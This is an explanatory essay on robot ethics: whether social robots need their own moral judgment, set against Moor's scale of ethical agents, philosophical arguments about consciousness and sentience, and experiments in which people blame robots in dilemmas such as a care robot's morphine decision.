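# Do robots need moral judgment if people treat them as moral agents anyway?

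## What the question asks

A social robot interacts and communicates with people to help, accompany, teach or care for them. Many philosophers hold that such a machine cannot be moral or immoral in the way a person can, because it lacks some inner capacity, such as consciousness or free will. Yet people blame robots, trust them and argue with them. Anyone who designs a social robot therefore has to decide whether it needs its own moral judgment or whether something simpler will do. The academic literature is young. In *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality*, the psychologist Bertram Malle (2015) counted 41 publications on robots and ethics up to 2004, 88 from 2005 to 2009, and 179 from 2010 to 2014.

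### The morphine case

Malle also describes a case that combines most of these difficulties. A cancer patient begs a robot nurse for more morphine, but the robot cannot reach the supervising doctor, who must approve the request. Malle describes the case in one sentence and does not offer a solution. He had already used it in an interview with Brown University (2014), along with the case of a rescue robot that hears faint cries from a child and an older adult under earthquake rubble and has to choose which to follow.

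The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz had worked through a close relative of the morphine case with him. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), describe a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. It prepares food, makes sure the person takes the right medicine, and must consult a remote supervisor before it gives any drug. It must also keep the person's pain as low as possible. One morning, after a very bad night, the person asks for pain medication. The wireless connection is down and repeated calls to the supervisor fail. If O stands for "it is obligatory that", the robot's rules come to this:

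- no permission → O(do not give the drug)
- person in pain → O(give the drug)

Both conditions hold, so both obligations apply, and no action can satisfy both. A program that only derives obligations from its rules then has no action it can take.

Scheutz and Malle suggest that if "ought" implies "can", a robot that cannot contact the supervisor has no duty to obtain permission, and may then also drop the ban on acting without it. The principle alone doesn't justify dropping the ban, since the robot can still withhold the drug. This matters little in their example, because they stipulate that the medication is harmless. But too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing, and the rule about the doctor exists partly for that reason. It would be dangerous for a robot to set the rule aside whenever the network failed, though always obeying it would sometimes leave a person in agony because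 the robot had no signal.

### Judging and being responsible

A moral agent is a being whose actions others can judge right or wrong, and whom they can fittingly hold responsible for those actions. A moral patient, in a sense unrelated to illness, is a being to whom others owe moral consideration. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, while the person asking for morphine is both. Whether a robot could be either is disputed. Even if a robot can do wrong, it doesn't follow that others owe it moral consideration.

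Moral judgment is a narrower capacity than moral agency. It is the ability to assess whether an action is permitted, required or wrong by moral norms or reasons. The robot at the bedside would have to assess its own options this way before acting. Malle distinguishes this kind of evaluation from blame, which is a judgment about a person that depends on what they caused, intended and could have prevented.

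Common definitions of "moral agent" blur the line between judging and being responsible. In another joint paper, Malle and Scheutz observe that these definitions mix the capacity to decide and act, the mastery of norms, and whatever properties invite or justify other people's judgments of the agent. An agent can have some of these without the others. Young children spot many norm violations well before they can reliably fit norms into their own plans. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan mention MedEthEx, a program that can advise doctors on how to weigh privacy against a duty of care. Such a program judges in some sense, but most people would still hold the doctor responsible for acting on bad advice. A person can also be responsible without having judged anything, as when a nurse gives the wrong dose without thinking.

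### Moor's four levels of ethical machine

The most widely used scale for classifying machines as ethical agents comes from the philosopher James Moor. His term "ethical agent" covers almost any device in its weakest sense and only people in its strongest. The first three columns below follow Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), and the last applies each level to the morphine case.

| Level | What marks it | Example | A care robot of this level when the patient begs for morphine |
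|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them | A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time | Leaves the patient better or worse off, whatever it does |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built ethical considerations, typically about safety, into the hardware or program | A cash machine that pays out the right amount | Keeps the drug locked until a doctor's approval arrives |
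| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information about varied situations and works out what to do, even where principles conflict | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting | Weighs the pain, the risk of the dose and the missing approval, and acts on the result |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something) | A normal adult human | Does the same, aware of what it is doing and free to do otherwise |

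For a designer, the important step is from implicit to explicit agents. Moor describes it as the difference between acting according to ethics and acting from ethics. The cash machine dispenses the correct sum, but its program contains no concept of honesty. Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit agents, because full agents are too ambitious for now and, he thinks, implicit agents are too limited for machines that are becoming more autonomous.

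Formosa and Ryan use a stricter version of the scale. They define an artificial moral agent as a machine that takes in information from its surroundings, makes ethical judgments on its own, and acts on them in complex and novel situations without human input at the time. This definition excludes watches and cash machines. They also split the explicit level in two. A domain-specific machine (their level 3a) can handle only one sort of moral problem. Their example is a self-driving car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because its program treats maximising total happiness as the right thing to do. They thought a very simple version of such a car could probably be built already, but left open whether anyone should build it. A general-purpose machine (level 3b) could handle almost any moral situation, including kinds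 its makers never foresaw. It would do everything a full ethical agent does, but without consciousness.

The morphine robot needs to be no more than a 3a machine, since its moral judgments only have to cover pain relief, drug risks and one patient's wishes. Consciousness and free will are two of the leading candidates for the essential capacity that some philosophers say robots lack. Moor's scale includes them only at its top level, so a designer can aim for explicit moral judgment without first settling whether a machine could have either.

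Writers disagree about whether explicit agents exist. The roboticist Alan Winfield thinks his robot is one. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), he explains that it simulates the consequences of each possible action and then picks one using harm-minimising rules. He calls it an "ethical zombie" because it cannot justify its decisions afterwards. In *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, Czyszczoń (2025) regards explicit agents as still largely a research programme, because they need a stronger formal ethics and algorithms that are fast and consistent. He classes most current systems, including self-driving cars, as implicit agents. Much of this disagreement comes from how much ethics each writer thinks a machine must represent to count as explicit.

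Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, also objects to the scale as a whole, arguing that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. Formosa and Ryan concede this for the lowest level, which would include a kettle that can burn your hand. If Wandmacher is right about the explicit level too, designers can still use the scale as they want to, to sort machines by how they arrive at what they do, but moving up the scale would not show that a robot has become a moral agent.

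### One fact, two conclusions

People treat robots as moral agents, at least sometimes. Malle reports that people readily blame a robot that breaks a norm, both in imagined scenarios and in actual encounters. Writers have drawn conclusions from this that seem opposed.

Some people think that robots don't need an inner capacity for moral judgment if people already treat them as moral agents. Czyszczoń attributes to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh a theory of "virtual moral agency", in which how people perceive the robot matters, rather than what it is. Suppose the cancer patient's family find out that the robot withheld morphine all night. They are angry with it, demand an explanation, and refuse to have it back in the room. On this view, the robot already has the role of a moral agent in their lives, and looking for something more inside the machine would add nothing.

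Others take the same anger as a reason to build some moral capacity into the robot. In *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots*, Scheutz, Malle and Briggs (2015) note that people who see a norm violated may blame the violator. They conclude that a robot has to anticipate violations and try to prevent them, and that when every available action violates some norm, it has to be able to justify the one it took. The designer should therefore make sure the robot can answer when the family asks why it did nothing.

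Neither conclusion follows just from the fact that people treat robots as moral agents. The relational argument also needs the premise that being a moral agent consists in being treated as one. People get angry at printers too, but hardly anyone infers that printers have duties. The design argument needs the premise that anyone who builds a robot that people will blame owes them one that can answer for what it does. A designer who saw the family's anger as a problem could instead try making the robot look and talk less like a colleague, so that people would be less inclined to blame it.

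The two conclusions are also more compatible than they look, because the relational one is about what a moral agent is and the design one is about what a robot should be able to do. Malle and Scheutz come close to holding both. In one paper, they write that machines' moral standing and abilities will emerge from the relations people are willing to form with them, and they urge designers to treat moral competence as a necessary attribute of future social robots.

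Scheutz argues in a chapter of his own that any ordinary decision in daily life can turn into one where every choice may harm somebody, and that moral capabilities therefore belong deep in a robot's control architecture. If he is right, robots need moral judgment even if nobody ever blames them for anything.

### Three senses of "need"

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "need", which is incomplete until someone adds what the robot needs moral judgment for.

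A robot might need moral judgment to be a moral agent. Whether it does depends on what moral agency is, so good behaviour can't settle the question without a theory of agency. If agency requires consciousness, a robot with flawless judgment about giving morphine would still not be a moral agent unless it were conscious. A robot with no moral judgment could be one if it is enough that other people perceive it that way.

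A robot might need moral judgment for people's blame and trust to be fitting. Blame is fitting when its target has the features that make blame appropriate, but people can feel blame, or find it useful, even when it is not fitting. Malle's account of blame is largely about its use. Blame gives a violator reasons not to repeat the offence, so it can regulate a robot only if the robot can learn from it. The robot need not fear criticism or feel hurt, but it must respond to the critic's reasons. Moor requires less, since a robot without full agency can still be causally responsible for harm, and its owners can then repair or reprogram it. Both proposals explain how to improve a robot after it causes harm, but not whether the family's resentment was appropriate. A critic can accept everything Malle says about learning and still deny that it was. Trust raises a parallel problem. Relatives who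 rely on the robot to count doses need only a reliable counter, but if they rely on it to know when to make an exception to a rule, they are trusting it to judge.

A robot might also need moral judgment to behave well, depending on its task. A vacuum cleaner can do its job without any. Moor points out that a chess program plays well without consciousness, and he suspects that good ethical decisions may likewise depend on having the right information and processing it properly. In the morphine case, a locked cabinet prevents an overdose but does nothing for the pain, which is a reason to want more than a lock. But being able to make a decision well doesn't entitle a robot to make it. Moor notes that a person could justifiably prefer to choose their own next meal even if a robot were perfectly able to choose it for them.

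These questions are separate, so answering one does not settle the other. Someone may believe that only conscious beings are moral agents and that anger at a robot is always misplaced, yet still want a bedside robot to weigh pain against risk because patients would fare better. Someone else may accept that robots become moral agents through the way people treat them, but think that locks, sensors and restricted uses are enough to keep a hospital safe.

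### What the designer has to decide

A designer can take the practical decisions in roughly the following order, since an early answer may make a later question unnecessary.

1. What will the robot do, and what will it have access to? A robot that cannot dispense drugs never faces the morphine request as a choice about the dose, though it may still have to respond to the person making it.
2. What would moral judgment be for: the robot's status, the fittingness of people's blame and trust, or its conduct?
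3. Would safety-only design be enough? This means preventing harm through sensors, limits and restricted uses, with no moral reasoning by the machine. Formosa and Ryan read the critics of artificial moral agents as asking for exactly this, which on Moor's scale is an implicit agent.
4. How far should the robot's looks, voice and manner of speaking encourage people to treat it as a moral agent?
5. If the robot is to judge, in which domain, and with which of the separate abilities that make up moral competence?
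6. When must it leave a decision to a human, what does it do when no human answers, and who is responsible for the result?
7. What evidence of its competence should the hospital demand before the robot is alone with a patient?

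## Which moral capacity robots are said to lack

Anyone who thinks the family's anger at the bedside robot is misplaced probably thinks the robot lacks something a nurse would have. Philosophers disagree about what that is, but most of their arguments have the same form. Let C stand for the missing property.

1. Only a being that has C is a moral agent.
2. C is inherent, so other people cannot confer it on a being by the way they treat it.
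3. Robots lack C.
4. Therefore robots are not moral agents, however people treat them.

C is the capacity that supposedly separates moral agents from everything else. Premises 1 and 3 are enough to show that robots are not moral agents. Premise 2 addresses how people treat robots, because if C were more like club membership, people could make robots moral agents by letting them in. Some critics reject premise 2 because they think agency depends on relationships. Others reject premise 1 because they think reliable behaviour is enough. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) takes this view of one kind of moral responsibility.

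Premise 3 has a strong and a weak version. The philosopher Deborah Johnson wrote in 2006 that computer systems are not moral agents and never can be. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) makes the weaker claim that present machines lack C, and she allows that a future robot might have it. On her version, the question has to be asked again for each new kind of machine.

### Two robots that behave alike

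One way to test whether C makes a difference is to imagine two care robots that look and sound the same, but only one has C. Each has a patient who begs for morphine while the connection to the doctor is down, and both robots do exactly the same thing. What difference has C made?

That depends on how closely the robots' behavior matches. If they have acted alike only in the cases so far, C may still make them act differently in the next one, and the hospital would want to know which robot has it. If they would act alike in every possible case, C cannot affect their conduct. It could still matter in another way, for instance by making it fitting to blame one robot and not the other, or it might make no difference that anyone could ever detect.

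### Intentions and freedom

Johnson's candidate for C is having intentions of one's own. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) quotes a passage in which she denies that computers have mental states and adds that, even if some of their states counted as mental, computers would have no "intendings to act arising from their freedom".

One objection to the first part is that most theories of belief, desire and intention define these states by what they do. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) reviews the main ones. Someone who packs a passport for Zurich is using the belief that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Intending to do something may be mostly a matter of having a plan. A robot that plans to reach the doctor, fails three times and then tries the ward sister has something that functions as an intention, so on these theories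 it has a fair claim to have one.

Freedom is harder to define. It could mean the ability to question one's goals, which Véliz argues algorithms lack. Some American for-profit colleges find applicants with software that looks for people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software cannot question whether it should prey on such people, and it cannot quit. This kind of freedom would affect conduct. If a hospital told both robots to save money on pain relief, the one that could assess its goals might object, and the other would comply. But people get their first goals from biology and upbringing rather than by choice, and revise some of them later. If the ability to revise goals is what matters, engineers could try to build it, though a hospital might have good reasons not to want it.

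Freedom could also mean that the agent could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. Véliz says she will avoid the question of free will, because our practices of holding people responsible work well enough without an answer to it. Yet she also says that we feel no moral outrage at algorithms because, given their design and input, they could not have acted otherwise. A determinist would say that a nurse, given her brain and her surroundings, could not have acted otherwise either. Freedom in this sense makes no difference to what the two robots do. It might matter for whether blame is fitting, but then it raises the same problem for blaming people.

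### Consciousness

According to Semler, the philosopher Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. "Consciousness" has two senses here. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if being in it feels like something, as being in pain does. It is access conscious if its content is available to other mental systems, such as memory and reasoning. A robot could register an injury, remember it and plan around it without feeling pain. Semler accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, so the dispute is over whether it also needs phenomenal consciousness.

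Semler imagines a team of engineers and philosophers who set out to build a robot that is a moral agent. They can give it any capacity they like except phenomenal consciousness. The robot would need to be able to do four things:

- **Act intentionally.** This takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and at least some of these have no feel.
- **Possess moral concepts.** The robot would not know what pain is like from the inside. It could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. People already think about each other's pain in this third-person way.
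- **Respond to moral reasons.** The robot must notice that a shortcut would injure a bystander, count that against taking the shortcut, and choose differently if the facts were different.
- **Understand morality.** Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case.

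Semler argues that none of these four abilities requires the robot to feel anything. Anyone who thinks a robot with all four would still not be a moral agent has to name another capacity that moral agency needs, or explain why the lack of feeling undermines one of the four.

This is a good objection to Himma, but it has limits that Semler acknowledges. No existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the possibility is partly speculative. Some theories of responsibility also centre on felt emotion, and people who hold them will not be persuaded. Nor does the argument show that today's machines have moral understanding. Semler notes that some AI systems already use even moral concepts accurately, but doubts that correct usage amounts to having a concept. Having one might also require the ability to recombine concepts freely and to tell moral norms from mere conventions.

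In principle, then, a conscious and a nonconscious robot could act alike, but building the nonconscious one could be difficult. Feelings help people notice quickly that something is morally wrong, and Semler says a nonconscious agent may have to make up for lacking them in other ways. For example, a nurse winces when a patient cries out. A nonconscious robot would need some other process that reliably gives the cry weight in its decisions, and does so quickly enough for the robot to help.

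### Judgment that nobody can write down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that robots cannot replicate moral judgment even in principle, because morality cannot be codified into rules that even someone without moral competence could apply correctly. If programming a robot means writing such rules, nobody can program moral judgment.

Véliz agrees that morality is not codifiable, and gives the example of a programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer and so might tell it not to make them cry. But vaccinations make children cry, so the programmer has to add an exception, and then another whenever a new case turns up. The machine is following a proxy for what matters, and sooner or later the proxy will fail to match it. A bedside robot that measured pain by groaning would be right about most patients but would underestimate the pain of a stoical one.

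The usual reply is that engineers no longer have to write the rules. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* dismisses the argument of Purves and his colleagues as based on an outdated picture of AI. A program that learns chess becomes sensitive to things like the safety of its king without representing them as written rules. The essay also describes Noah Goodall's proposal to train a neural network for self-driving cars on recordings and simulations of crashes and near misses, after people had scored the possible actions as morally better or worse. Language models learn from examples too, so an argument about rules that programmers write does not apply to them directly. Semler argues more generally that if codifiability is the problem, it comes from how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

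This refutes the claim that robots could never judge well because nobody can write the rules. The worry about proxies remains, since a network that learns from human scores may learn what the scorers tended to approve of, which is also a proxy. A robot with judgment and a robot with only a good proxy will probably act differently in some situation nobody planned for, and that is the kind of difference a hospital would care about most.

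Purves and his colleagues also care about whether an agent acts for the right reasons. Suppose one robot gives the drug because the patient is in pain, and the other because the ward has a target for quiet nights. They do the same thing tonight, but they will act differently once a patient suffers silently. If they acted the same way in every possible situation, it would be hard to say what it means for only one of them to act because of the pain. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves (2017) appeal to consciousness here, so this part of the argument depends on the previous candidate.

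### Sentience and moral zombies

Véliz narrows consciousness to sentience, the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. She starts from the philosophical zombie, a creature physically identical to a human being but with no experience. A moral zombie gives to charity, betrays its friends and apologises just as people do, but feels nothing. Véliz thinks we can conceive of such a creature, but not as a moral agent. She considers algorithms partial versions of it.

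Véliz argues that moral agents govern themselves and answer to others for what they do, and that both require responding to moral reasons as reasons. In her view, a consideration is a reason for an agent only if it matters to the agent, and nothing matters to a being that cannot feel. If someone asks a zombie that has never felt pain to get off her foot because it hurts, Véliz doubts that the zombie moves for that reason. She does not require an agent to have felt every kind of pain. People who have never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour, because they have some idea of what pain is like.

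Semler replies that if a little experience of pain is enough to understand labour, depression or exile, most of that understanding must come from something other than the experience. Having been sad is not enough to understand depression, and people can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea of what its pain is like. Semler then imagines a zombie that has harmed someone and can say why it acted, explain why the act was wrong, and offer to compensate the victim. Semler asks why the absence of a feeling should excuse it.

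The moral zombie also raises a problem for one of Véliz's own claims. She says that Moor's explicit and full ethical agents are one category, because no machine will identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without sentience. If she is right, a designer cannot aim for explicit moral judgment and leave sentience aside. But a moral zombie, by definition, lacks sentience and responds to ethical problems exactly as a person does, so if moral zombies are conceivable, adequate responses without sentience are too. To show that no real machine will respond this way, Véliz has to rely on the claim that morality is not codifiable, as she does in answering the functionalist objection that acting like a moral agent is enough to be one.

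Her other answer to that objection, which she considers more important, is that blaming algorithms would let the people who design and deploy them escape responsibility. This is a good reason to be careful about calling machines moral agents, but it doesn't show that they aren't moral agents, just as a guilty employer's wish to shift the blame to an employee doesn't show that the employee is innocent.

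Sentience clearly matters for punishment. Véliz points out that locking up a robot punishes it only if it values its freedom. A robot without sentience could not suffer for what it had done, even if it behaved exactly like a sentient one, so blame that aims to make a wrongdoer suffer would be pointless against it. Whether milder kinds of blame would also be out of place depends on how central suffering is to blame.

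### Guilt and other moral emotions

Even on Véliz's view, being able to feel pain does not seem to be enough for moral agency. Psychopaths are sentient and often intelligent, but they show no genuine remorse and little sympathy for their victims. Véliz follows philosophers who deny that psychopaths are full moral agents. She concludes that intelligence alone does not make a moral agent, and suggests that moral emotions such as guilt and compassion may be necessary as well as sentience.

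According to Semler, the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno went further in 2016, arguing that nobody without emotions can fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness. Rodogno compares such a person to a blind woman who has a device that tells her the light frequency of everything she touches. She could draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people draw, but would miss the connections between colours and moods, which depend on what colours look like. Semler answers that she could still learn that blue makes people calm, and even find out why. He thinks it would be odd to say that she had no concept of red because a few inferences were harder for her.

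Psychopaths are better evidence than the colour example, since their lack of feeling seems to go along with treating people badly. But Semler points out that they also have wide-ranging problems with rational self-control, which might explain the behaviour just as well. Psychopaths might also be moral agents who understand what is wrong and do it anyway. Emotions can also make conduct worse. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration would not cloud their decisions.

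The essay in The Gradient proposes a state called "machine guilt" that would do what guilt does without feeling unpleasant. When people criticized the robot, it would represent that it had done something wrong and how serious the wrong was, then revise its evaluation of its options. A robot that had left a patient in pain for too long would then be less ready to wait next time. The essay claims this only for a particular domain and does not claim that the robot would be a full moral agent.

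A robot without the mechanism of machine guilt would be liable to repeat its mistakes, but lacking the feeling of guilt need not affect its conduct. Machine guilt would be enough for blame to work as Malle describes, but it would not satisfy a relative who wants the robot to be sorry.

### Standing behind one's words

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, traces what machines lack to the kind of life they have. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita and begins with the example of a man, Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam stops treatment, his father's organs could save three people. If he continues it, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that can predict what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice and sleeps soundly.

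Most people will feel that Adam has done something foolish, although nobody would mind if he let an app work out his mortgage payments. Sparrow explains the difference by saying that ethical problems are personal. Anyone competent could calculate the payments for him, but the decision about his father is Adam's own, and he will feel the remorse if it turns out to be wrong.

Adam's story alone doesn't show that machines lack anything, since he would be just as shallow if he obeyed a wise uncle without thinking. Sparrow therefore needs a further argument about moral authority. He accepts that people can give each other good moral advice, but thinks its weight depends partly on whether the adviser stands behind it, which shows in their face, their voice and the life they have led. The same sentence can be profound from one person and glib from another. A machine has no life of that kind and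 no sufficiently expressive body, so it can be neither wise nor foolish. We also can't make sense of the idea that guilt has blighted its life. Sparrow concludes that no ethical decision is ever a decision *for* the machine.

The argument is weakest on the role of the body. Even if we couldn't tell real remorse from an imitation in a machine, it doesn't obviously follow that a machine could have none. A person with total facial paralysis can feel remorse. Sparrow would presumably answer that we understand such a person against the background of ordinary human lives, which machines do not share. He follows Wittgenstein in thinking that we see emotions in other people's faces rather than infer them from evidence, so the word "remorse" has no use where nothing could count as seeing it. Sparrow and Flenady admit that the details are controversial and go against a long tradition that separates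 minds from bodies. The argument also becomes harder to defend as social robots acquire more expressive faces. Sparrow says that if a machine ever had the expressive powers and the place in our lives that he describes, he would no longer be sure it was a machine.

Sparrow's argument is about who decided on the dose, not whether the robot will get it wrong. He accepts that designers can make machines better or worse at achieving set goals, and concludes that designers and users are responsible for what the machines do. Where the stakes are high enough, he thinks this may be a strong reason not to use AI.

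Sparrow and Flenady extend the argument from what machines do to what they say, and apply it briefly to a language model. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it and behaving accordingly. On this view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire without knowing that this is a reason to leave has not really made the claim. Sparrow and Flenady noted that OpenAI's ChatGPT, at the time, could sometimes report that a red thing is coloured and cannot also be green. But it could not stop at a red light, and nobody could hold it responsible for failing to stop.

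These are separate shortcomings. An engineer could remove the first by connecting a language model to a robot's wheels and brakes. The second would remain, and according to Sparrow and Flenady it means that the robot cannot testify. If it tells the patient that another dose is safe, its words give the patient no reason to believe this unless some person vouches for the machine. They accept that a machine's output can be useful evidence, and compare it to the squawk of a parrot that reliably squawks when it sees something red. So robots with and without C might be equally accurate about doses. For a robot without C, the hospital would need to name someone who answers for its statements. That person need not fully understand how the robot works if they have good grounds for thinking it reliable.

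### Reasons that only people have

All of these philosophers treat C as a condition of being a moral agent. In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho grants for the sake of argument that robots are moral agents in a thin sense, meaning that their actions have effects we can judge right or wrong. The robots Ho considers follow moral norms without supervision, but they have no emotions or consciousness and are not persons. Ho argues that some acts permissible for a human are not permissible for such a robot in the same situation.

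The argument depends on reasons that come from relationships. A mother, for example, has a reason to make her obese seven-year-old lose weight that his doctor doesn't have. Ho thinks human beings in general have a much weaker relationship of this sort with each other. The philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that people by default expect goodwill from each other, and respond with gratitude when they find it and resentment when they find ill will. If a stranger sees a woman fall on the stairs and walks off, the woman can reasonably resent it, even if she could get up alone. Robots without emotions or a will are not part of this relationship, and Ho calls the reasons that come from it "human-relative".

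Ho's main example is paternalism, which means interfering with someone against their will for their own good. Tom is seriously ill, in great pain, and has decided after careful thought to end his life. In one version, a robot stops him. In another, a passer-by called Rachel tries to talk him out of it, fails, and then stops him. Ho supposes both interventions are justified but finds the first more awful, because Rachel acts out of care and Tom can resent her, hear her out and perhaps forgive her, whereas the robot has no will for him to be angry at.

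So far this shows only that Rachel has a stronger case than the robot for interfering. For the same act to be permissible for her and wrong for the robot, the other reasons must be closely balanced. Ho doesn't assign numbers to the reasons, but suppose those against interfering weigh 5 and those for it that anyone would have weigh 4. The robot must then leave Tom alone, but Rachel may step in if her human-relative reason adds another 2. Other reasons can also outweigh the human-relative one. Ho accepts that the robot may be the better choice when a rescue is dangerous or the robot is much better at it.

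This extra reason may not exist in Tom's case. Being able to be meaningfully angry with Rachel afterwards is a consolation to Tom, but it is a strange reason for overriding him. Expecting people to show concern for each other also doesn't amount to permitting them to use force. And Tom's anger at the robot is not entirely without a target, since Ho says he may properly direct it at the people who deployed the robot. Ho denies that this makes the robot a mere stand-in for them. A father who buys an excellent care robot to bring up his daughter may mean well, but she could reasonably conclude that he doesn't love her enough.

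The argument has some force in the morphine case. A nurse who refuses a dose for the patient's own good can sit down, face the patient's anger and explain herself as someone who cares. If that makes her refusal easier to justify, a hospital should be slower to let a robot refuse on the same grounds, even if the robot would refuse in the same cases and in the same words.

The two robots from the test raise a similar question about which one should make decisions. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that there is sometimes a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a nonconscious one as the decision-maker, even if the conscious agent is no better at deciding. Some decisions call for more than moral agency because they involve relationships or forms of responsibility in which felt emotion and moral status matter. A patient who wants company as well as a decision about the dose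 might reasonably prefer the robot that can feel.

The hospital might prefer the robot without C. Ho thinks it would be unwise to create robots that are persons, because they would have human rights and nobody could use them merely as tools. If C is sentience or consciousness, the robot that has it may be a moral patient, and the hospital would then have to ask whether it may leave that robot on duty every night.

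## How far people treat robots as moral agents

To predict how patients and their families will react to a robot on the ward, the hospital needs evidence about people, which these arguments don't provide. Psychologists have been collecting such evidence for more than a decade, mostly by having volunteers read a story about a robot and rate how much blame the robot deserves. In a few experiments, a robot has wronged the volunteers in person.

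### The robot that withheld a prize

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot from the Japanese research institute ATR. Robovie walked with the student to an aquarium, taught them about bonsai trees, complimented them and made a dry joke. It then ran a game with a $20 prize, which the student lost because Robovie misjudged how well they had done. Hidden operators controlled the robot and supplied its social skills.

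In *Coding Manual for the Study*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2013) describe how they coded the sessions. They classed what each student said to Robovie during the dispute as no objection, an objection without an accusation, or an accusation. A 50-minute interview followed, covering Robovie, a vending machine and a human being. The coding used scales for responsibility and accountability, and it also sorted the reasons students gave, such as that Robovie is only an artefact or that it has intentions.

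In the interviews, 65% of the students attributed at least some accountability to Robovie. They held it less accountable than they would a person, but more accountable than a vending machine. People often get annoyed with machines, so the students apparently meant something more than annoyance. However, a student had to attribute only a little accountability to be counted in the 65%. With only 40 people interviewed, the true share among similar students could be from about half to nearly four-fifths.

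The students' other answers don't form a clear view of what Robovie is. According to Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*, 63% said they could generally trust it, 70% thought it could be their friend, and 78% would forgive it if it upset them. Since 65% held it accountable for the lost prize, some students seem to have been ready to forgive a robot they did not hold accountable.

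### Blame in the mine

Most later experiments use written dilemmas because researchers can't stage life-and-death decisions in a laboratory. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 people. Participants read about either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" noticing four miners in a train with no working brakes or steering. The train will hit a wall and kill them unless the repairman or robot switches it to a side rail, where it would kill one miner working there. Participants blamed the human more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot more for leaving it alone.

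*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) tested for this human-robot asymmetry in three more experiments with Americans. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) tested the story in Japan, then a variant in both Japan and the United States. In some versions, the agent has to open a chute and drop a cart onto the tracks instead of switching the train. The table gives the average blame on a slider from no blame to the most blame possible.

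| Experiment | Human acts | Human refrains | Robot acts | Robot refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, experiment 1, picture of a mechanical robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Experiment 3, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Experiment 3, picture of a mechanical robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, experiment 1, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
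| Experiment 2, Japan and US together | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

Every row shows an asymmetry in blame, but the asymmetries differ. In the 2016 experiments, the main difference is that people blamed the human far more than the robot for sacrificing the miner. In the 2021 experiments, people blamed the two about equally for the sacrifice but blamed the robot more than the human for refraining. They blamed both more for acting than for refraining. The claim that people blame robots more for inaction could therefore mean more than they blame robots for acting or more than they blame humans for inaction, and the 2021 results support only the second.

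Part of the discrepancy probably comes from how the researchers treated participants who rejected the question. In the first 2016 experiment, 35.5% of participants wrote that an artificial agent is not a proper target of blame. Many of them set the blame slider to zero, which lowered the robot's average. The 2016 averages include these participants, while Komatsu and colleagues removed people who gave such answers before analysing blame.

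The effect is also small and somewhat fragile. Malle and Scheutz's second experiment, with 941 people, did not reproduce it. In their first, it disappeared when they described the action as directing the train "toward the single miner" rather than switching it. For the text-only comparison in experiment 3, they report a p-value of .031, which is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real asymmetry. That figure fits a one-sided test; the usual two-sided test would give about .06. Komatsu and colleagues cite an average effect of a quarter of a standard deviation across a series of studies by Scheutz and Malle with more than 3,000 Americans. Their own American sample showed no significant effect by itself.

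In 2025, Malle, Scheutz, Komatsu and four others published a longer paper on the same dilemma in *Cognition*. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*, Bonnefon counts more than 20 studies across that paper and another on euthanasia decisions. He takes them as a sign of how much work a satisfying theory of these judgments will need.

Malle and Scheutz also claim that a robot's looks matter. Participants in their first experiment read identical stories about the repair robot, but some saw a drawing of a mechanical robot and others a humanoid one. The mechanical robot received 7.4 points more blame for refraining than for acting, and the humanoid robot 10.3 points less, which is closer to how people judged the human. But the two robots did not differ significantly from each other (p = .11). Only the mechanical robot's pattern differed reliably from the human's, which is weaker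 evidence that looks matter than a reliable difference between the two robots would be. A disembodied "AI" with no human features also produced the human-like pattern, and Malle and Scheutz say they have no ready explanation for this.

### Are robots under different norms?

Komatsu and colleagues distinguish blame from norm judgments, which are about what an agent may or should do and can be made before anyone has acted. In their second experiment, 50.6% of the Japanese participants thought the robot was permitted to open the chute, but only 39.7% thought a human was. The American figures were nearly the same for both, at 54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human.

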